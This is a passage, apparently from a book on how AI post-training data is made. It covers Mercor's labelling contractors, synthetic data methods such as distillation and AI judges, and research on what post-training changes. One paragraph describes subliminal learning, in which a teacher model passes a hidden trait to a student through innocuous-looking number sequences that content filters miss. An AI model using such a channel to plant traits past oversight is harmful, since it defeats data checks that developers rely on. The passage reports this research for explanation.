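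All of them depend on much the same customers. Dzieza describes about half a dozen AI companies that buy this data in bulk, in contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Hornstein notes in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor would be at risk if one of the big laboratories switched to a competitor. Mercor hopes to sell enough tests and training to ordinary businesses that foundation-model companies provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

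### Sudden stops, pay cuts and lawsuits

Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Projects stop like this partly because of how developers use data. A developer orders a batch of, say, chemistry tasks, then pauses to see how they affect its model. It may then change the instructions, ask for biology instead, or buy from another supplier. Suppliers often get little warning themselves. They keep many more people available than they need, which costs them almost nothing because contractors aren't paid while they wait.

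When work does arrive, people rush to claim it. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that projects grew more demanding over time, while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Software called Insightful recorded activity on their computers, and Mercor could deduct time it classed as unproductive. One contractor began switching the software off and working unpaid to stay within the target. Moneywise reports similar complaints about surveillance. A person who rated answers from Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic told The Guardian in 2025 that she had to read, check and rate about 500 words in 15 minutes, down from an earlier limit of 30.

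The largest pay cut that Dzieza describes came in November 2025. Mercor ended the Instagram project early, then invited the same people to do the same job for $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in states where the minimum was higher than $16, but people already on the project could continue. Mercor said the new project offered steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours.

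In the six months or so before Dzieza's article, workers filed three class actions against Mercor. They argue that the company controls their work so closely that they should legally count as employees, with protections such as overtime pay. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

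That reply answers the complaints about sudden endings better than the ones about surveillance or pay. People who joined Mercor early, however, described good pay and supervisors they could talk to. Managers in the industry say that data companies often start this way to attract workers from established rivals, and that conditions get worse as the companies compete for contracts. *Feeding the machine* (2025) recounts that Mercor began selling data after engineers it had recruited for Scale complained of missing pay.

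### Cheating, sabotage and a breach

Time pressure can also damage the data. One retail expert had eight hours to write a prompt that a model couldn't handle, but the limit was later cut to five hours and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write the prompt.

Suppliers forbid contractors from using AI to do this work, because customers are paying for human judgment. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents that Cox obtained about OpenAI projects, some with more than 10,000 contractors. According to the documents, reviewers must look for AI-written work but may not use detection software, which is described there as unreliable. They instead watch for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously quick completion. One contractor said that managers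 dismiss people "all the time" for using AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference. The earlier calculation about labellers' errors suggests that one person doing this would indeed make little difference. If one of 200 equally productive labellers reversed every verdict, the number of labels needed would rise by about 2 per cent. If one in ten did so, it would rise by 56 per cent.

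Data companies can also hold confidential material. Each laboratory's instructions to labellers reveal what it is trying to improve, and some projects include users' conversations. Cox found that hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT chats, which can contain personal information. In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor through a compromised software supplier. Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by late July, according to the Chinese summary, which cites Wired. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach.

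### Paid to teach a model one's own job

An Emmy-winning documentary-maker told a fellow Mercor contractor that he was "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Others have seen models learn to do their part of the work. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, found that a model no longer needed her corrections after about a week. A linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when the model began to find the right papers on even the most obscure languages he asked about. Soon he could complete one a week at best. When the project ended, he found openings only for people such as doctors and teachers, and five months later he was still out of work.

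The favourable view is that this is a new occupation that may last. Advisor Perspectives calls it a clear example of new work created by AI. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, since the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks that nobody has yet tested a model on. Some contractors are well paid. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, as Foody discussed in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, and Dzieza met a playwright earning $10,000 a month. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that many workers see training AI as perhaps the only way to stay relevant.

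Both accounts can be true. Mercor's revenue shows that total demand for experts has been growing very quickly, but demand for one kind of expertise can still end quickly, as it did for the linguist, and growth in medical projects doesn't help him. The occupation will last only as long as developers keep finding new subjects faster than models learn the old ones. They have done so for only a few years, mostly with money from a handful of companies. The individual stories are also weak evidence of what is typical, since reporters tend to hear from people with strong feelings about the work.

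A professional who refuses the work doesn't protect the profession, because the laboratory can hire someone else. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who studies automation, told Dzieza that this lets companies play workers off against one another and pay less for their knowledge. He suggests union-like organisations that would own such data collectively and bargain over it. That is difficult because the contracts forbid workers to describe their projects in any detail, even to colleagues.

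## Can AI models produce the data instead?

Suppliers dismiss contractors who let a chatbot do their work, but developers use models to produce post-training data in far larger amounts than people could write. To make this synthetic data, a model can write the prompts, write the answers, or judge which answer is better. In many datasets, people do one of these jobs. For Olmo 3's chat demonstrations, for example, people wrote only the prompts.

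### Writing the prompts

A base model given a list of requests tends to add another request. This makes it a poor assistant, but Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used this tendency to produce data in *Self-Instruct*. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, then prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two generated by GPT-3. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.

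GPT-3 also wrote an input and an answer for each new task. One answer, for example, is a letter from a pet to an owner who has become less affectionate. If a task had only a few possible answers, the software chose the answer first and had GPT-3 write an input to match. Without this step, GPT-3 would have written mostly correct sentences for a task about spotting grammatical errors. A filter dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an earlier one, leaving 52,445.

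One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 instructions and their answers. She or he found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 tasks it had not trained on, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. GPT-3 learned to do what an instruction asks and then stop, which even a partly wrong answer can teach if it has the right form. It can hardly have learned new facts, since it had written the data itself.

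### Writing the answers

A developer can get more accurate answers by having a stronger model write them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 tasks and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, or under a cent each. Fine-tuning Meta's smallest LLaMA model on them to make the Alpaca model took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89.

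That near tie reflects only five readers' impressions of the answers, mostly to everyday requests such as emails. Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had not been true for decades. It had also learned to give short answers like its teacher's.

Models have since taken over most of this job. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that distillation now gives better answers than most people can write at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He says the change came with GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to write or check data without close supervision.

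Ordinary distillation has a weakness with long answers. The student trains only on its teacher's text, so when it later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a point that no demonstration covered, and more mistakes tend to follow. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token:

$$A = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

Here $A$ is the score, and $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the probabilities the two models assign to the token the student chose, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.1, the score is −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a verifiable reward provides one number for the whole answer. Lambert lists Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading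 models trained with newer forms of distillation. The method requires the teacher's probabilities and usually a shared token vocabulary, so it mainly suits developers who can run the teacher themselves.

### Judging the answers

Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already replaced human judgments of harm with a model's. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did the same for general requests in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason each time. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so a reward model could not simply learn that one family's style meant quality.

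A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted people's choices in four human datasets 66.8 per cent of the time on average. That is respectable, since two people usually agree on 60 to 80 per cent of comparisons. Adding human comparisons from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed on the fourth dataset, which contributed no training data (65.1 and 65.2 per cent), so the human comparisons mostly helped the model predict choices from the same sources.

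### One synthetic comparison, from persona to verdict

Banerjee and colleagues built about 105,000 synthetic comparisons for helpfulness. Their software draws a persona from a public collection. Suppose the persona is a beekeeper preparing hives for winter. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model is given a sample conversation as a guide to format and length, told to choose a different topic, and then writes the beekeeper's opening message. It continues the conversation for up to three turns, writing both speakers' messages. At the last turn it writes two replies, which differ because each uses different random numbers.

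Programs then clean the text. They cut a reply at the point where the model starts writing the other speaker's turn, and discard conversations that are unusually long or short or that contain stock phrases. This filtering removes about half of the original 214,528 conversations. For each one that remains, a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compares the two replies 32 times. The order of the replies varies because AI judges can favour whichever comes first. The reply with more votes becomes the chosen answer, and the software drops tied pairs.

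Generating the conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, so each finished comparison cost about one cent in total. With one judge vote per pair instead of 32, each would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues used this pipeline, and a similar one for summaries, to test how best to spend a fixed budget. They trained three open base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on $100 to $1,000 worth of human or synthetic comparisons. For human data, they also tested a $13,000 budget, which buys 10,000 comparisons. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. They used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

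| | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human comparison | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Price of a synthetic comparison | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Human comparisons for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| Synthetic comparisons for $1,000 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| Models for which $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result | Llama and Qwen | None |

On helpfulness, no human dataset beat synthetic data at the same price. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then it levelled off. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. With up to $1,000 of the best human data, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, the models were hardly better than their untrained versions, but they kept improving as the amount of data grew.

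On summaries, a little human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent after 230 human comparisons, then rose to 28 per cent after 769. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to its starting level and reached only 53 per cent after 12,000. Price alone can't explain this result, because synthetic data produced most of its gain within the first $100, which bought about 5,200 pairs, while 10,000 human comparisons still fell short.

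Splitting the budget did not combine the strengths of the two sources. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes to human data, the numbers of comparisons are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

where each $c$ is the price of one comparison. For helpfulness, the human price is about 130 times the synthetic one, so spending 90 per cent of the money on people still gives about 14 synthetic comparisons for every human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested splits with 95 to 99 per cent for human data, at a total of $13,000. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52 and 56 per cent with mixtures, compared with 59 with human data and 72 with synthetic data.

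The experiment trained only small models, and the model that wrote the synthetic answers was also small. The AI judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the two researchers checked only 50 pairs per task. The judge did not simply reward long answers, since models trained on synthetic helpfulness data wrote much shorter answers than models trained on HelpSteer3.

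Banerjee and colleagues estimated the human price by dividing the $60,000 that Ganguli and colleagues reported as their minimum payment to crowd workers for a 2022 dataset by the number of examples. Their conclusions were the same at prices between $1.00 and $1.60 per example. At the $5 to $20 that Lambert gives for a commercial comparison, 10,000 comparisons would cost $50,000 to $200,000, which would make the human data look even worse.

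The two kinds of data also differ in the answers being judged. The human comparisons of summaries come from Stiennon et al. (2020), so people were often choosing between the outputs of much older models, while the synthetic summaries come from a more recent one. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the quality of the answers rather than the quality of the judgments. Neither task needs a doctor or a lawyer, so the result is also weak evidence about whether expert data is worth its price.

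### When imitation stops helping

Training a model to imitate a higher-scoring model's answers can lower its test scores, as Ettinger and colleagues found with Olmo 3. Their 7-billion-parameter model had already trained on about two million demonstrations and averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in their preference data, averaged 83.2. When they trained Olmo to imitate those answers, its average fell to 64.5. They suspect that the answers were weaker than the demonstrations Olmo had already learned from.

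The same answers became useful when Ettinger and colleagues paired each one with an answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model that averaged 35.1, and trained Olmo with DPO to prefer the larger model's answer. Olmo's average rose to 72.9, with the largest gains in maths and programming, although it became slightly worse at following checkable instructions. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher score after this stage than without it (74.1 compared with 71.9 in a single run of each).

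*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is as good as its own. The paper demonstrates this with the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 on average before training.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
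| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

The two training methods explain these results. Under supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the answer as it stands, with three headings and whatever faults it has. A DPO update, leaving aside its size, moves the parameters in the direction

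$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The first term makes the chosen answer $y_w$ more probable, and the second makes the rejected answer $y_l$ less probable. The two terms largely cancel for features the answers share, such as a clumsy opening. Training therefore pushes the model mainly toward what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one, which here is having more headings. The loss can always fall a little further in that direction, so the model may end up using far more headings than the chosen answer does. After this training, the Llama model turned almost every word into a heading.

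For more realistic tasks, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data behind Tülu 3. The original data contained answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's judgments of them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used no judge and always labeled a 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on 11 tests. The smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, but the larger model's answers are better on average. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that two teacher models that would each make a student model worse can together improve it if one teacher is better than the other.

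Pairing can therefore make a developer less dependent on a stronger teacher, but the gains can be small. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter one, its average score rose by only 0.4 points. As the headings suggest, training could also exaggerate any other consistent difference between the two models, even one unrelated to quality.

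### What the student inherits

A student model can copy its teacher's name as well as its mistakes. Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mention other developers and added 290 examples about Olmo's identity. In the preference pairs, they filtered only the chosen answers, because a rejected answer with something wrong in it may provide a useful contrast.

AI judges pass on their biases in a similar way. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while synthetic ones have low noise and high bias. More labels can average out people's random errors, as the earlier calculation showed, but they can't correct an error that a judge makes every time. In the pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues, about 92 per cent of the judge's 32 votes on a pair of helpful replies agreed with the majority. The verdicts are therefore stable, but the judge could be repeating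 the same error.

Models tend to overrate their own writing. *BridgeAlign* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared web documents on subjects such as history and law with versions written by a model, using the same model as the judge. The web documents usually scored lower, partly because they were untidy and partly, the researchers think, because the judge favoured its own text. Always choosing the human version did not work either, because the model being trained learned superficial signs of who had written a text.

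One model can pass some traits to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers may then name the cat as its favourite animal. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known case, the share of answers naming the owl as favourite rose from 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

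Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a Qwen model. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. A filter that searches for mentions of cats or owls would find nothing to remove. The extent of the risk is less clear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing costs by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters may face less risk. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test the explanation on the GPT models.

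### Loss of variety over repeated rounds

If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare features can disappear by chance. Suppose that one in a hundred of a model's answers uses a regional dialect. A developer samples 300 answers, trains the next model to match them and discards the older data. The chance that the sample contains no dialect at all is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, in which case no later model will be trained on it. After ten rounds of this process, the chance that the dialect has vanished is about 60 per cent. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the general decline caused by this kind of training.

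The remedy is to keep the original data, so that the dialect stays in every training set. Lambert says collapse mostly occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, and that using human data, using several different teacher models and removing duplicates largely prevent it. In Interconnects in 2024, he called the fear of collapse overblown because only a contrived experiment would discard the original data.

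Even a single round can lack variety. Despite the personas, the model Banerjee and colleagues used kept repeating a few openings, and one of the conversations they discarded begins "I've been thinking a lot about politics recently". They suspect their synthetic data stopped helping so early because they relied on one writer and one judge.

A developer can add variety from existing human writing without hiring anyone. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took web documents on 14 subjects, from philosophy to sport, and had a model write a request that each document could answer, then answer it using the document. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained on the results averaged 57.8 on 16 tests, compared with 55.2 when trained on answers written without the documents. Qwen's own finished assistant of that size averaged 60.7.

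### Who may train on whose outputs?

OpenAI's ban on using its models to build competitors kept the first version of Dolly out of commercial use. It was also one reason Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca. In Interconnects, Lambert suggests that companies added such terms when they realised how valuable synthetic data was. He says Meta later dropped its own restriction because the company benefits when other open models improve.

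The terms became an international issue in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. When Nature published the R1 research that September, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages that included AI-written text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

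Companies that object to distillation argue that it lets rivals take the results of expensive research and that the copies may lack the original's safeguards. Critics reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Both points can be fair, but neither shows whether a particular model was distilled from another. Output in which a model is named as ChatGPT is weak evidence, since the model may have learned this in pretraining. Account records are better evidence, but outsiders usually can't inspect them.

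### What developers still buy from people

Companies like Mercor have grown rapidly even though human data costs at least a hundred times as much as synthetic data. Laboratories still buy human preference data, for example. In 2024, Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend his whole alignment data budget on preferences rather than demonstrations, according to Interconnects. Lambert reports that academic studies find synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. He adds that nobody has published a study of whether human data gives finer control over a finished product or its personality. The academic studies usually score models on standard tests, often with an AI judge, so the laboratories may know of benefits that the studies don't measure.

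People also decide what counts as correct. AI judges can grade millions of answers cheaply, but Lambert says that people still need to write the tests and their reference labels. Some research suggests having a model label most comparisons and people label the difficult ones. NVIDIA combines human preferences bought from Scale AI with judgments from models.

Even highly automated pipelines use some human work of this kind. In *HSS-Synth*, experts wrote the 12 quality criteria that the model used to select web documents. *BridgeAlign* used the same kind of criteria, and 20 people rated more than 400 documents to check whether a model applied the criteria as people would. The model that produced the data agreed with the majority human rating 86 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 91 per cent of the time.

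## What does the added data change in a model, and what does it leave alone?

After their work on LIMA, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its manner of answering from post-training. Researchers can test this by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. The claim about knowledge holds up fairly well, but post-training can change whether an answer is right as well as how the model presents it.

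### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, in subjects from law to wine. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the post-trained model 74.0. Each prompt included solved questions, which gave the base model a pattern to continue. OpenAI could not compare written answers as fairly, because how it collected them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

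Post-training raised scores on some exams and lowered them on others. The microeconomics score fell from 90.0 to 76.7, while the chemistry score rose from 58.3 to 71.7. Some of these shifts may be due to chance. On one maths contest the score rose from 20 to 32 per cent, but the contest has only 25 questions, so the model got three more right.

The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around attractive false answers, but the post-trained version did much better. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes" over the familiar proverb. A base model is likely to favour the proverb because people write it so often. Its training data probably also included accounts of old dogs learning tricks, so post-training could have changed the answer without supplying the fact. However, some of the gain could come from TruthfulQA questions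 in the post-training data, which OpenAI did not check for.

Post-training also worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 are right; if only 60 are right, the model is overconfident. OpenAI measured GPT-4's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the options A to D on exam-style questions. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy closely, but the post-trained model's matched much less closely.

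The two training objectives suggest a reason. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the evidence makes A right 80 per cent of the time, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. Next-token prediction and a reward of one point per correct answer then maximise different quantities:

$$0.8\log q + 0.2\log(1-q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6\,q$$

The first is highest at $q = 0.8$, so prediction trains the model to match the true odds. The second keeps rising until $q = 1$, so a model trained only for points should always pick A. This can only be part of the explanation, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect, and GPT-4's reward came largely from labellers' preferences rather than marked exams.

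Users usually see a model's confidence as stated in its answer, which is separate from its token probabilities. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models for an answer and then for the probability that it was correct. For each case, they retrieved training examples that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled only the request for a confidence figure, then estimated which had more influence on the figure the model gave. In OLMo 2 13B, the examples about the subject had more influence only 0.78 times as often as the others. In OLMo 2 7B, the ratio was 1.42. Post-training raised this ratio in some models and lowered it in others. The estimates are indirect, but they suggest that a model can learn to sound sure from text unrelated to the question.

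### InstructGPT's gains and losses

InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 made something up in 41 per cent of answers and InstructGPT in 21 per cent. A model can improve at these tasks without learning more about the world, because the prompt contains all the information it needs.

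When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model had become better at following instructions, whether they called for respectful or toxic text. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes.

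Some of the best evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from requests that the training data hardly covered. InstructGPT's data was almost all in English. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. InstructGPT can't have learned French from so little French data, so it must have applied a habit of answering requests, picked up mostly from English examples, to a language it had already learned. The habit carried over imperfectly, since InstructGPT often answered foreign-language requests in English.

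RLHF lowered scores on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. With pretraining text mixed in, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

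These losses are hard to reconcile with the simple view that post-training changes a model's manner and leaves its knowledge and abilities alone. But they don't show that the model lost any knowledge. It may still be able to translate but be less likely to do so in the form the test required.

### How much information does it take to adapt a model?

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has said exactly what "knowledge" and "manner" mean. Supporters of the hypothesis point out that a few examples, a small change to the parameters or a good prompt can turn a base model into a capable assistant. Critics reply that scores on many tasks keep rising with much more training, which they would not do if the ability were already there. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that covers both arguments:

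$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ a target score, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $P_\theta$ a program that can use the model. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program must contain everything it adds to the model, such as a prompt, new parameters or fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations and writing a prompt are then two ways to build a program, and researchers can compare the lengths of the resulting programs in bits. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model allows short programs to do many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

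Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones that worked. They tested three open models on maths, translation and following instructions. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong results. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly 100,000 times the size of that program.

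They also compared two of the models at different stages of training. Strong results first became possible after pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts. But base models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get their best results, whereas post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. The exact gap is uncertain because shorter programs may exist that nobody has found. If the gap is anywhere near that large, post-training stores a good deal of information about how to do these tasks, even when the base model already contained what was needed. Both sides are therefore partly right, since a base model needs only a small addition to perform well but a much larger one to perform at its best.

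### What a model represents and what it answers

Scores can't show whether a model that answers wrongly lacks the information or fails to use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. The main tool was the probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the information is present in the model. Laubrock compared the probes' results with the models' own answers, using the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answer words.

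One task was to say whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Pick one text of each kind at random, and see how often the model leans further towards "AI" for the AI text. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Laubrock reports a sensitivity score, $d'$, which converts to this percentage by

$$\text{share of pairs in the right order} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Typical probes ordered 83 per cent of pairs correctly for students' chat messages, 97 per cent for newspaper articles and over 99 per cent for textbook summaries. Simple counts of words did about as well, so the clues were ordinary matters of style. The models' answers made little use of them and were often below chance.

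Post-training made these answers worse on average. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34, enough to take a model from 60 per cent to 50. The effect varied a lot, and one model, OLMo 2, improved on the chat messages. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI-written chats used more verbs than the students' own. Laubrock suspects the cause is an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal.

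Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model put only 27 per cent of pairs in the right order when it answered, and OLMo 2 put 71 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to practically 100 per cent for Apertus and 99 per cent for OLMo 2. The base models seem to have ignored the "not" and judged only whether the city was in the country. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already answered correctly, and Laubrock presumes that their pretraining data contained text resembling instructions.

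The fine-tuning data offers a clue to why the two tasks moved in opposite directions. OLMo 2's contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and Laubrock found no request in it to judge who wrote a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of German news texts. In one version the labels were correct, and in another they were random. Converted to the share of pairs in the right order, the results were:

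| Texts to judge | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | 54% | Over 99% |
| Local newspaper articles | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 51% | 84% |
| Students' chat messages | 44% | 34% |

Training on about 2,000 correct labels took the model from guessing to reliably detecting AI writing in three kinds of text, but made it worse at detecting it in the fourth, chat. The features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat. Laubrock checked this by fitting a probe for AI-written news in the base model and applying it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated strongly with the answers of the model trained on correct labels (0.68) and hardly at all with those of the model trained on random labels (0.04). Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model to use features it already represented, even where they were misleading.

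This supports the part of the hypothesis that the information comes from pretraining, and so does an experiment by Laubrock, who swapped internal states between base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus while the models judged authorship. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at the words of the text had no effect. Swapping them at the question and the answer cue transferred most or all of the change.

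The same experiments suggest that post-training changes more than a model's manner. For textbook summaries, replacing the first 8 of the base Apertus model's 32 layers with those from the fine-tuned version was enough to ruin its judgment. For negated statements, fine-tuning took OLMo 2's judgments from mostly wrong to almost always right. Swapping only the states at the statement itself transferred 82 per cent of that improvement at one layer, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the sentence.

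Larger models may behave differently. The training experiment also does not explain the drop seen after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model can learn from demonstrations that it could not have written itself. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks strengthens only attempts that the model makes itself, so researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

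The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, then over $k$ attempts it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

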